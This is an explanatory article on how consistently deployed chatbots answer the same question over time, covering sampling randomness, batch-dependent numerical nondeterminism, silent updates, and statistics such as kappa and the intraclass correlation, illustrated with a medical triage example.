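# Test-retest reliability and day-to-day drift in deployed chatbots

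## What it means for a chatbot to give the same answer twice

The test-retest reliability of a chatbot is how closely its answers agree when someone asks the same product the same question on separate occasions. The term comes from psychology, where researchers check a questionnaire by giving it to the same people twice. With chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the product itself is being tested. Its reliability matters in practice because people use these products to make decisions about their health, money and legal affairs.

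Suppose a patient tells a chatbot on Monday that he has been short of breath since the weekend and asks what to do. The chatbot tells him to go to hospital at once. On Wednesday he pastes the same words into a new conversation, and it tells him to wait at home and see how things go. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, call such a pair of answers a "major triage inconsistency" (triage is the sorting of patients by urgency). They put 150 questions about breathing and lung disease to three chatbots in two rounds, and physicians rated the urgency of each answer on a five-level scale, from calling an ambulance to managing at home. An inconsistency was major if the two answers were two or more levels apart, or if they moved between emergency care and home or routine care.

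A patient who asks a chatbot the same question twice and gets different answers does not know which to follow and cannot tell why they differ. The same system may have produced a different answer by chance. The company may have changed the product between the two answers. Or the product may have used something besides the question, such as a note saved from an earlier chat.

### Which differences matter

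Chatbots often phrase the same advice differently each time, and most of that variation does no harm. Xiao and colleagues therefore defined consistency by clinical content. Their reviewers ignored differences in wording, order and detail unless these changed the interpretation of the symptoms or what the patient would probably do. Two answers were consistent if they would lead to the same action. They were "clinically meaningfully different" if they diverged on urgency, treatment or medication, and "contradictory" if their interpretations were opposed or their recommendations incompatible.

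Two answers can be worded almost identically but give different advice. If one says "today" where the other says "Friday", the patient acts differently. Reviewers therefore need rules for extracting each recommendation before comparing the answers. Xiao and colleagues' reviewers recorded the level of care that an answer recommended for the symptoms in the question, and ignored advice that depended on symptoms the patient had not mentioned. Without that rule, any answer ending in "call an ambulance if your lips turn blue" might count as sending the patient to hospital.

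When the output is a number, whether two answers count as the same can depend on where they fall on the scale as well as how far apart they are. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked chatbots to score government actions from -5 (very harmful) to +5 (very beneficial). If a score moves from +4 to +2, the action is still judged beneficial, but a move of the same size from +1 to -1 changes the judgement to harmful. Any reliability figure therefore depends on someone's decision about which differences count, and two studies of the same product can report different figures for that reason alone.

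### Reliability and accuracy

A chatbot can be reliably wrong. If the breathless patient has a blood clot in the lung and the chatbot tells him on both days to rest at home, its test-retest reliability on that question is perfect, but the advice could kill him. Xiao and colleagues counted such pairs of answers as consistent and warned readers not to mistake consistency for safety.

Agreement between repeated answers is only loosely connected to accuracy. If a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and a chatbot gives the right one with probability *p* each time, independently, then two of its answers agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This probability is 0.82 both for a chatbot that is right 90% of the time and for one that is right 10% of the time.

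Inconsistency is stronger evidence of error than consistency is of accuracy. If only one answer is right and a chatbot splits 70 to 30 between two answers, it can be right at most 70% of the time. In this sense, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) puts reliability before validity, because an instrument that gives unstable readings cannot be valid, whatever the theory behind it. Asking a second chatbot does not solve the problem because, as Vasilyev points out, models trained on similar data may share errors.

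Unstable errors are also harder to catch when people test a product before relying on it. A single test will expose a mistake that the chatbot makes every time, but it will usually miss one that the chatbot makes one time in ten.

### The layers of a chatbot product

A chatbot has several parts, and its provider can change most of them separately. The central part is the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The model uses them to calculate a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one) from the text so far, and the system builds its answer one token at a time. The weights stay the same during conversations, but they change when the provider trains the model further, replaces it with a smaller model trained to imitate it, or stores the weights at lower precision to reduce computing.

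Serving software runs the model's weights on hardware. It groups many users' questions into batches, distributes them across the chips, and picks each token according to settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice is.

The provider adds instructions and controls around this core. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. Safety filters check the question or the answer and can block or replace it. Routing determines which of several models handles a request, and may depend on the user's subscription or on an experiment the provider is running on some of its users.

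Web search and other tools add outside material to the model's input, such as the text of pages that a search finds. Memory adds facts saved from earlier conversations. The outermost layer is the interface, where the user chooses a model or mode, types the question and reads the formatted answer.

People reach the stack through a chat interface or an API (application programming interface). The chat interface is the website or app that the public uses, where the provider chooses the version, the hidden instructions and the tools. Developers use the API to send questions to a model from their own software, usually with more control over version and settings. Some APIs also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens. An endpoint is one model offered by one provider through an API, so the same model on two companies' servers makes two endpoints.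 A hospital that builds its own assistant for patients would normally use an API, and would write the system prompt and design the interface itself.

The table below shows who can change what. It adapts a layer-by-layer comparison from *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026).

| Layer | In the chat interface | Through the API |
| --- | --- | --- |
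| Model weights | Provider; the user at most picks a model name from a menu | Provider; the developer can often hold to one version while the provider offers it |
| Serving software and hardware | Provider | Provider; the developer can adjust the settings that the API exposes, such as temperature |
| System prompt | Provider; the user can sometimes add custom instructions | Developer |
| Safety filters | Provider | Provider, or the cloud company that hosts the model; the developer can add more |
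| Routing | Provider | Provider; the developer names a model but does not see the path behind the name |
| Web search and tools | Provider; the user can switch some off; anyone who publishes on the web can alter what a search finds | Developer, who normally has to switch them on |
| Memory | User and provider | Developer, who decides what earlier text to send along |
| Interface | Provider | Developer |

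Lin advises researchers to measure reliability through the API, because web interfaces seldom let them fix the version or settings and may add memory or custom instructions that contaminate the test. This is sound advice for studying a model, but the breathless patient uses the chat interface, and measuring through the API leaves out several of the layers that shape his answer.

### Version names

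A developer who wants the same model next month has to know whether they are requesting a snapshot or an alias. A snapshot is a model version with a fixed identifier that the provider says will not change. An alias is a model name that the provider can point at newer versions. In OpenAI's *Changelog*, for instance, gpt-5.6 is an alias that routes requests to gpt-5.6-sol.

A model's name does not always show whether it refers to a fixed snapshot or is an alias that can be moved to a newer one. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, used to put dates in its snapshot names. It also offered shorter, undated aliases for those models, which it moved to the newest snapshot, typically within about a week of its release. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, the names have had no date, but each still refers to a snapshot, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning*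 that the underlying model will stay constant for as long as the identifier exists, but this guarantee does not cover aliases.

Model identifiers do not last forever. OpenAI has announced that it will shut down the snapshot gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 on April 1, 2027, so anyone building on it will have to move to another model by then.

Fixing a chatbot's settings does not fix its version. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) notes that setting the temperature to zero reduces randomness within one snapshot but does not keep that snapshot in service. Using a snapshot fixes the model, but the provider can still change filters or other parts around it. In the chat interface, the user sees a product name, and providers do not generally reveal which exact version produced a given answer.

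### Three sources of variation

The first source of differing answers is chance within an unchanged service. If the provider froze every layer and the patient asked his question in a thousand fresh conversations, he might get "go to hospital" 800 times and "wait at home" 200 times, because the software picks tokens partly at random and the servers do not compute in exactly the same way each time. Such differences are run-to-run variation, which is part of the product as it stands.

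A change in the service can shift how often the chatbot gives each answer, for example from an 800–200 split over 1,000 runs to a 500–500 split. The provider may install new weights, rewrite the system prompt, tighten a filter or send the question to another model. It may announce the change or make it as a silent update, which alters behaviour without any public link to a named version and date.

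The remaining source is a change in the question or its context, such as a rewording. In an Oxford study, volunteers described the same medical emergency in their own words to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. One described a sudden headache, the worst ever, with a stiff neck, and GPT-4o said to go to the emergency room (*Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, The New York Times, 2026). Another described a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o said to rest in a dark, quiet room (*Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, Science News). The researchers do not know why small changes in the description had so large an effect. Some of the difference may have been justified, since the suddenness of a headache is a warning sign. In any case, the volunteers asked two different questions. Lin calls agreement across rewordings with the same meaning parallel-forms reliability,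 and a product can do well on this and badly on test-retest reliability, or the reverse.

The context can also change while the user's words stay the same. If the question is one of forty in a list, the order of the list may affect the answer. The chatbot's memory feature may add a remark about asthma from last month's conversation. A web search on Wednesday may turn up a news story that did not exist on Monday.

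Drift is a gradual or sudden change over time in the distribution of answers that a product gives to the same question, whatever the cause. An unannounced update can produce drift, but a chatbot that searches the web can also drift after a week of news, without any change by the provider.

### Why two answers cannot show the cause

The patient's two answers are one draw from Monday's distribution and one from Wednesday's. If the service did not change and had an 80% chance of answering "hospital" each time, the two answers would differ with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If an update on Tuesday cut that chance to 50%, they would differ with probability 0.5. A mismatched pair is only about 1.6 times as likely after this large change as after none, so it is very weak evidence of a change. A matching pair is no better as evidence of stability, because it would occur half the time even after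 the update. A hundred answers from each day would be enough to detect the update, since about 80 would be "hospital" on Monday and about 50 on Wednesday.

Xiao and colleagues also could not see whether any company had changed its product between their two rounds, so they declined to attribute the differences between rounds to chance alone. They collected both rounds through the public web interfaces in the first half of July 2026, with five idle days in between, and switched memory off where they could.

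Separating the sources of variation requires repeating questions on two time scales. When the same question is asked several times in quick succession, the answers differ mostly by chance. When the same questions are asked again days or weeks later, the differences reflect both chance and anything that has changed since, so any variation beyond the short-term level needs explaining. A fixed collection of questions used for this purpose is called a reference question set. Even if the extra variation is real, researchers may not be able to find its cause within the product. Wang and colleagues note that without access to the separate layers, researchers cannot tell a new model from a revised system prompt.

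Comparing answers also requires attention to context. Vasilyev ran each list of questions twice a day for 30 days, always in a fresh temporary chat, with the second run directly after the first. Both runs on a given day used the same item order, which was randomized again each day. Comparisons between days therefore mix the effect of a new order with the effect of time, and Vasilyev acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate them. An additional daily run with the items in the same order all month would have helped to do so.

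## Why an unchanged chatbot gives different answers

When a user sends a question, the model scores every token in its vocabulary for how well it would continue the text so far. The software converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the end and runs the calculation again, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 rounds. The answers to two identical questions can diverge in any round, either because the pick is random or because the scores differ slightly.

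### How chance enters each token

Temperature controls the random pick. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the standard formula, known as the softmax, for the probability of picking token *i* at temperature *T*:

*P*(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, and the sum in the denominator runs over every token in the vocabulary.

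Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. At temperature 1 their exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, so the first token has a probability of 7.39 / 10.11, or about 73%, and the second about 27%. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the scores to 4 and 2, which changes the probabilities to about 88% and 12%. At 0.1 the second token's chance is about 1 in 22,000. At 0 the formula would divide by zero, so serving software simply takes the highest-scoring token every time.

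Developers add this randomness on purpose. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) explain in *Evidence for Daily and Weekly Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance* that it helps balance quality against variety in a model's output and keeps the model from repeating itself.

Developers cannot always switch off this randomness, even through the API. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that setting the temperature to 0.2 returns an error because the model accepts only the default value of 1. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 also reject any temperature other than the default. OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests on to many providers, ignores the setting for Claude Sonnet 5. This is worse than an error, because a developer who sets the temperature to 0 gets a normal reply and no sign that the setting had no effect.

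### Why temperature 0 is not enough

Always taking the top token removes the random draw, but the scores can still vary. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4. Starting with 1230 + 4 gives 1234, which rounds to 1230, and adding the second 4 gives 1230 again after rounding. Starting with 4 + 4 gives 8, and 1230 + 8 is 1238, which rounds to 1240. A model computes its scores from a vast number of such sums. When two tokens are almost tied for first place, a rounding difference can swap them.

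Most models run on GPUs, processors with many cores that work in parallel. The operations that a language model needs to produce a token do not normally depend on which core finishes first, so a server that received exactly the same set of requests twice would return exactly the same answers. Many engineers used to attribute differing answers to cores finishing, and therefore adding their results, in an unpredictable order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, rejected this explanation. They multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got exactly the same bits each time.

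But a user controls only one request in that set. Servers process many people's requests together in a batch, and the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip, called kernels, adapt to the batch's size. With a large batch, each core can add up a whole sum for one request. With a small batch this would leave cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum between cores and then adds the subtotals. Grouping the same numbers differently changes the rounding. The breathless patient's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is when he asks, although the model does not use other people's text to answer him. Servers running on other kinds of processor have the same problem, according to He and colleagues.

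Like batching, reusing earlier results can change how a request's sums are grouped. Servers often keep the results of processing a stretch of text for reuse. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detent* that a request whose opening has already been processed has its sums grouped differently from one handled in a single pass. Successive requests are also likely to reach different GPUs, according to Chauvin and colleagues, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the GPUs can change the responses significantly.

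Outsiders can watch this noise in a commercial product if its API returns log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks in August 2025 and recorded the log probabilities for the first token of the reply. These figures exist before any random pick, so temperature plays no part in them. A perfectly repeatable service would have returned the same values every time, but they fluctuated around an average. (Outsiders who use log probabilities to detect changes in a model have to look past this noise.)

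### The batch-invariant fix

Thinking Machines Lab tested how much the noise affects whole answers by giving the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different texts, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to and including the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. At token 103, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". This difference split the answers into only two groups, so nearly all of the variety came from later differences.

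To remove this variation, He and colleagues used batch-invariant kernels, which add up a request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For matrix multiplication, they used one kernel configuration for all sizes. For attention, the operation that relates each token to the ones before it, they split the text into pieces of a fixed size, whereas standard kernels vary the size with the load. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

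Batch-invariant processing was slower. In a test with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, the widely used open-source serving program vLLM took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with its standard settings. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42, about 62% longer than with the standard settings.

Other developers quickly adopted the idea. Less than two weeks later, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a version for SGLang, another open-source serving program. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts that version's overhead at about 34%. vLLM now has a batch-invariant mode for NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips, but its documentation, *Batch Invariance*, still describes the mode as a beta feature, and the operator has to turn it on. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek built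 end-to-end batch-invariant kernels for its V4 models, with what its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), calls minimal overhead. Its stated reasons are easier debugging and consistent behaviour between training and use, which matter more directly to the laboratory than to its chatbot's users.

Published estimates of how much deterministic serving slows a server vary widely, because the slowdown depends on the model, the traffic and the software. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when one request in a batch of 11 needs a deterministic answer. The server had to run the whole batch through slower kernels, and its throughput fell by 56%. They suggested that this kind of slowdown might explain why operators mostly kept deterministic serving for debugging and verification. In their alternative, the server generates tokens at normal speed, rechecks short stretches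 of them in a fixed arrangement, and goes back to the last matching token if it finds a mismatch.

Two methods from November 2026 make answers repeatable with much less slowdown. Xin and colleagues found that the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. Their own system, which keeps the fast kernels but stops the batch from influencing which one the server uses, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. *BlockLock* (2026) reports an overhead of 5.4% to 6.9% from holding the shape of the batch constant. The experiments used open models on a handful of GPUs, so they do not show how much these methods would slow a service with hundreds of millions of users. But they weaken the argument that repeatable answers are too slow to offer even as an option.

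A deterministic mode does not require temperature 0. A random number generator started from the same seed produces the same sequence of numbers, so a server can repeat its random choices. Xin and colleagues replayed 512 answers sampled at temperature 1 on each of three models, with different requests in the batch, and every answer matched bit for bit.

Their guarantee holds only within one deployment, with the same model, software, hardware arrangement and settings. A provider that spreads its traffic over several kinds of chip could run every server deterministically and still return different answers to the same question. Only whoever runs the server, not the patient, can choose to run it deterministically.

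### How one token changes the rest

Each token the software picks becomes part of the text from which the model calculates the next one. Once one answer contains "wait" where another contains "go", the model is continuing two different texts, and nothing in the process steers them back to the same wording.

Small risks per token add up over a long answer. If each token has an independent 0.1% chance of changing between runs, a 500-token answer stays the same with probability 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%, and diverges about 39% of the time. At the same rate, a 100-token answer would diverge about 10% of the time and a 2,000-token answer about 86% of the time.

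In a real answer, most of the risk that rounding will change the text comes from a few tokens. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), which examined token probabilities across several models and GPUs, found that numerical noise has a significant effect on tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and a negligible one near 0 or 1. After "Feynman was born on May 11," the year is practically certain, so rounding will not change it. The answers split at the description of his birthplace, which had two plausible openings.

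Gond and colleagues traced this process in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They ran 350 requests one at a time to get reference answers of 512 tokens, then repeated them under realistic traffic. The new answers typically matched the reference for hundreds of tokens, and some matched to the end. After the first mismatch, most differed from the reference again almost immediately.

Models that write out their reasoning before answering produce more tokens, so their outputs have more places to diverge. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found this divergence especially pronounced in such models, where a small early rounding difference can lead to a different line of reasoning and reduce accuracy. Claude Opus 5 reasons by default, whereas Opus 4.8 did so only on request, so a developer who upgrades without changing any settings may also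 make divergence more likely.

### From different wording to different answers

When a chatbot's wording changes, its final answer often stays the same. Xin and colleagues gave two open models 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load, always choosing the most likely token. With SGLang's standard settings, the wording of Qwen3-30B-A3B's solution changed on 790 problems (60%), but its final answer changed on only 33 (2.5%). Llama 3.1 70B's wording changed on 484 problems and its final answer on 16. Roughly as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so each model's overall accuracy moved by no more than 0.3 percentage points and, taken alone, would have made the model look stable.

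GPT-5 behaved similarly in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025). Three identical runs each had a success rate close to 96%, but the number of valid test cases stayed the same across runs for only 33 of the 43 software requirements. The temperature, which OpenAI fixes, contributed to this variation along with any numerical noise.

Earlier measurements on commercial services found larger swings. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, August 2024) reports tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3 and Mixtral 8x7B. Each model answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions ten times through hosted APIs, with temperature 0 and a fixed seed. On some sets, accuracy differed by 5% to 15% between the best and worst runs.

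The paper's summary also reports a much more alarming figure, a gap of up to 70% between "best possible" and "worst possible" performance. The best case counts a question as right if any of the ten runs got it right, and the worst case counts it as wrong if any run got it wrong, so the gap is not a difference between two actual runs. Under these rules, Mixtral scored 75% in the best case and 3% in the worst on college mathematics. The gap shows how many individual questions were answered correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others, which is what matters to a person who asks one question once.

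The consistency of models' answers depended heavily on the task. Over ten runs, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time to 99.6% of questions about whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, but to half of the college mathematics questions. Models also tended to be less consistent when they wrote longer answers.

Atil and colleagues could only guess at the cause, because they had no access to the providers' servers. But when they ran the smaller Llama 3 model on their own GPUs, without the optimisations that commercial services use for speed, it gave the same answers every time. This fits the explanation Thinking Machines Lab gave a year later. The models are old, so the percentages should not be applied to current products.

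In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) gave open-ended prompts, such as a request for advice on starting a vegetable garden, to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini through the API and to Llama 3.1 8B on a local machine, running each prompt 20 or 30 times. For each prompt, she divided the number of distinct texts by the number of runs. At temperature 0, this ratio averaged 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.09 for Llama. At temperature 0.7, it averaged 0.99 for both, so almost every run produced a new text.

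The score of 0.24 is the number of distinct texts divided by the number of runs, though the paper treats it as the share of runs that differed. Thirty identical texts would score 0.03, and 0.24 over 30 runs means about seven distinct texts, which could be one common answer and six that each appeared once, or seven equally frequent answers. The measure also counts a text as new if only a comma changed. Nicholson calls the local model Llama 3.1 8B in some places and the Llama 3 8B base model in another, and does not explain why its output varied at all when it ran alone with a fixed seed. The contrast between the two temperatures is too large for these problems to explain, but the exact values at temperature 0 deserve little weight.

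### What the chat interface adds

All of these experiments sent a fixed text to a named model. Routing, web search and memory in a chat interface can add further variation.

Routing can send a request to a different model. Chauvin and colleagues mention that some providers might switch to lighter models at peak times, and Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that busy servers might send requests to versions with less precise weights. Both are conjectures from outside the companies. Anthropic documents a milder case for developers. Claude Opus 5 comes with filters for cybersecurity misuse, and a developer can have blocked requests sent automatically to another model, such as Claude Opus 4.8. If a filter blocks a borderline request only some of the time, the model that answers it will vary.

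Web search adds another source of random variation. The model generally writes its search queries token by token, like the rest of its output, so two runs can search for different words, read different pages and give different advice. One run may search while the other answers from the model's training. Restricting the sources reduces some of this variation. OpenAI offers developers healthcare configurations in which any web search goes to a dedicated index of medical sources. This keeps forum posts out of the answer, but the query and the choice of pages can still vary.

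If memory is on, asking a question can affect the next answer, because the product may save a note on Monday that the model reads on Wednesday. Hidden instructions that include today's date also change the model's input from day to day, even if the patient types the same question. Both are changes in context rather than run-to-run variation.

### What determinism cannot fix

Suppose a provider removed all of this variation by holding routing, search results, memory and hidden instructions constant and serving the model with batch-invariant kernels at temperature 0. The patient would then get the same answer every time he pasted in the same question. But adding even an irrelevant word such as "please" could change the answer, because the model would calculate its scores from a different text, and wherever two tokens were nearly tied, the other one might now come first.

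Nicholson's data give a rough idea of how much the wording of an answer depends on the wording of the prompt. When she replaced words in the prompts with synonyms or made other small changes that kept the meaning, still at temperature 0, the ratio of distinct texts to runs rose from 0.24 to 0.57 for GPT-4o mini and from 0.09 to 0.27 for Llama. She did not check whether the advice also changed.

Determinism can also hide how close a decision was. If the model gives "go to hospital" a probability of 51% and "wait at home" 49% at the token that decides the answer, a deterministic system recommends hospital every time, just as it would at 99%. With sampling at temperature 1, a hundred repetitions would reveal the near tie. Without that randomness, a tester has to vary the wording of the question, or read the log probabilities if the API returns them.

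## How repeatability is measured, and how the measures mislead

Researchers measure repeatability by asking a chatbot the same questions at least twice and calculating how consistent the answers are. There are several ways to calculate this, and the same answers can look excellent by one measure and poor by another.

### Raw agreement

Raw agreement is the share of questions on which two rounds of answers match. With more than two rounds, researchers can count it in different ways. Suppose a chatbot answers one question ten times, saying "go to hospital" nine times and "wait at home" once. The most common answer appears in 90% of the runs, but only 36 of the 45 possible pairs of runs match, or 80%. A researcher who counts only questions with ten identical answers would score this one as a failure. A paper may report any of these figures as "consistency", so the reader has to check which one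 it used.

Raw agreement has no natural pass mark. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which compares language models with human survey respondents, found that people gave the same answer to a duplicated personality item about 73% of the time, while the models ranged from 54% for Qwen to 99% for Gemma. A higher figure is not always better, because a model that picked the middle option for every item would score 100%.

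Answers from two rounds of testing can match by chance. Suppose a chatbot answers "not urgent" to 95% of a set of health questions and "urgent" to the other 5%, which are picked at random in each round. Two rounds match if both answers are "not urgent" (0.95² = 90.25%) or both are "urgent" (0.05² = 0.25%), so they agree on about 90.5% of questions. The answers are unrelated to how urgent the questions are, but a paper could truthfully report agreement above 90%.

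Researchers can also compare the texts, for instance by dividing the number of distinct words that two answers share by the number that appear in either. "You do not need to go to hospital" and "You do need to go to hospital" share six of seven words, a similarity of 86%. "Call an ambulance" and "Dial 999 now" share none. Newer methods turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compare the lists. They recognise paraphrases better, but can still score two answers on the same topic as similar when their advice differs. Text similarity helps show that something has changed, but it is a poor measure of whether the patient would do the same thing.

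### Kappa

Kappa corrects raw agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance, is 1 if all answers match and 0 if they match no more often than chance would produce. If a chatbot labels 95% of questions "not urgent" at random, two runs will agree on about 90.5% of the questions. Chance agreement is also 90.5%, so kappa is about 0.

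Chance agreement depends on how common each category is, so the same raw agreement can produce very different kappas. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, give an example from veterinary medicine. Two examiners judged whether 60 dogs were fit for breeding, based on each dog's left eye. They agreed on passing 52 dogs and failing one, and disagreed on seven, so raw agreement was 53 of 60, or 88%. One examiner had passed 58 dogs and the other 53, so chance agreement was (58 × 53 + 2 × 7) / 60² = 86%, and kappa was only 0.18. The researchers then rearranged the data so that the examiners agreed on passing 27 dogs and failing 26, with the same seven disagreements. Raw agreement was still 88%, but kappa rose to 0.77.

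Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* traces it to data in which most cases fall into one category. The low value reflects the examiners' real difficulty with the rare category. Kowalska and colleagues measure agreement on a single category by doubling the number of cases that both examiners put there, then dividing by that doubled number plus the number of disagreements. For the failed dogs this is 2 / (2 + 7), or 22%, against 94% for the passed ones. A chatbot's "urgent" answers are often the rare category, and an inconsistency in them could kill someone.

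Kappas are therefore not comparable across question sets with different shares of urgent cases. A kappa that depends on a handful of rare answers is also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval around the 0.18, for example, runs from −0.02 to 0.38. If every answer falls into one category, chance agreement is 1 and kappa is undefined, because its formula gives zero divided by zero.

Some researchers avoid low kappas by using an adjusted version, PABAK, which is twice the observed agreement minus 1. For the chatbot that assigns "urgent" at random, PABAK is 2 × 0.905 − 1 = 0.81, a high score even though the two rounds are unrelated. Kowalska and colleagues recommend such indices as an aid to interpreting kappa but not as a replacement. Agreement on the "urgent" category alone is only 5%, which makes this chatbot's unreliability clear.

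Two variants of kappa are common in chatbot studies. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two rounds. Weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement. This suits triage levels, where a change from "ambulance" to "emergency department" matters less than a change from "ambulance" to "home".

### The intraclass correlation

When graders score answers on a numerical scale, researchers usually report the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, define its basic form as a ratio of variances:

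ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + random variance)

In a chatbot study, the items are usually questions. If the typical scores of different questions have a variance of 1.0 and the scores for repeated answers to one question have a variance of 0.25, the ICC is 1.0 / 1.25 = 0.80. If the researchers switch to questions of more similar difficulty, so that the variance between them falls to 0.1, the ICC drops to 0.1 / 0.35 = 0.29, even though the chatbot is just as consistent.

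Izadi, Mosavari and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, put 40 patient questions about weight-loss surgery to seven chatbots twice, and surgeons scored each answer from −1 (potentially harmful) to 3 (accurate and comprehensive). ChatGPT-4 received identical scores in both rounds on 37 questions (92%) and Perplexity on only 25 (62.5%), yet their intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs) were almost the same, at 0.541 and 0.540. The chatbots date from late 2023, so the results are weak evidence about current products.

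ChatGPT-4's published averages imply that 75 of its 80 scores were 3 and the other five were 2. Because its scores varied so little between questions, three mismatches were enough to lower its ICC to 0.54. Perplexity's scores were spread over much more of the scale. Its random variance was roughly twenty times ChatGPT-4's, but its variance between questions was larger by about the same factor, so its ICC was also 0.54. Despite the equal ICCs, a patient would have been much better off with ChatGPT-4.

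### One answer or an average

An ICC can describe a single answer or the average of several. Averaging cancels out some of the random variation, so it gives a higher figure. If a study reports the ICC for the average of *k* rounds, the value for a single round is

single ICC = average ICC / (*k* − (*k* − 1) × average ICC)

*Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* advises choosing between the reliability of a single measurement and that of an average according to how people will use the measurement. A patient normally reads one answer, so the single-measurement value applies. The value for an average would suit a hospital that asked the chatbot five times and combined the scores.

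Izadi and colleagues do not say whether they report reliability for a single round or for the average of two. But ChatGPT-4's scores can only have been 36 pairs of 3 and 3, one pair of 2 and 2, and three mismatched pairs. These scores give 0.541 for the average of two rounds and 0.37 for a single round.

In another study, the choice between average and single ICCs accounts for the whole gap between two measures. In *AI's ability to interpret unlabeled anatomy images and supplement educational research*, Hyeamang, Sekhar and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to identify structures in anatomical images in two rounds, typically 24 hours apart. They report an average ICC and Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure related to kappa. The ICC was 0.770 and alpha was 0.625 for ChatGPT-4o, compared with 0.505 and 0.338 for Claude. Converting the ICCs to single values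 gives 0.626 and 0.338, almost the same as the alphas.

Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, found a wider gap. They had four models mark 122 short case summaries by medical students, five times each, on six criteria with scores of 0–1 or 0–2. Mistral 7B, a small open model, had ICCs of 0.88 to 0.92, depending on the prompt, but Fleiss' kappas of only 0.32 to 0.52. These ICCs are for the average of five runs. For a single run they are about 0.59 to 0.70, which removes much of the gap. Some of the remaining gap probably arises because Fleiss' kappa counts any change in score as a complete mismatch, while the ICC penalises a change from 0 to 2 more than one from 0 to 1.

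The ICC and the kappa both compare the model's runs only with each other. An offset between the model's scoring scale and the human experts' scale, which Stadler and colleagues suggest as another possible explanation, therefore cannot be the cause. A model that marked every summary too harshly by the same amount in all five runs would get a perfect ICC and a perfect kappa.

| System | Other measure | Published ICC | ICC for a single answer |
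| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-4 (Izadi and colleagues) | 92% identical scores | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Perplexity (Izadi and colleagues) | 62.5% identical scores | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Mistral 7B (Stadler and colleagues) | Fleiss' kappa 0.32–0.52 | 0.88–0.92 | 0.59–0.70 |
| ChatGPT-4o (Hyeamang and colleagues) | Krippendorff's alpha 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Hyeamang and colleagues) | Krippendorff's alpha 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

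*The single-answer values are calculated from the published ones. Those for Perplexity assume the same type of ICC as for ChatGPT-4.*

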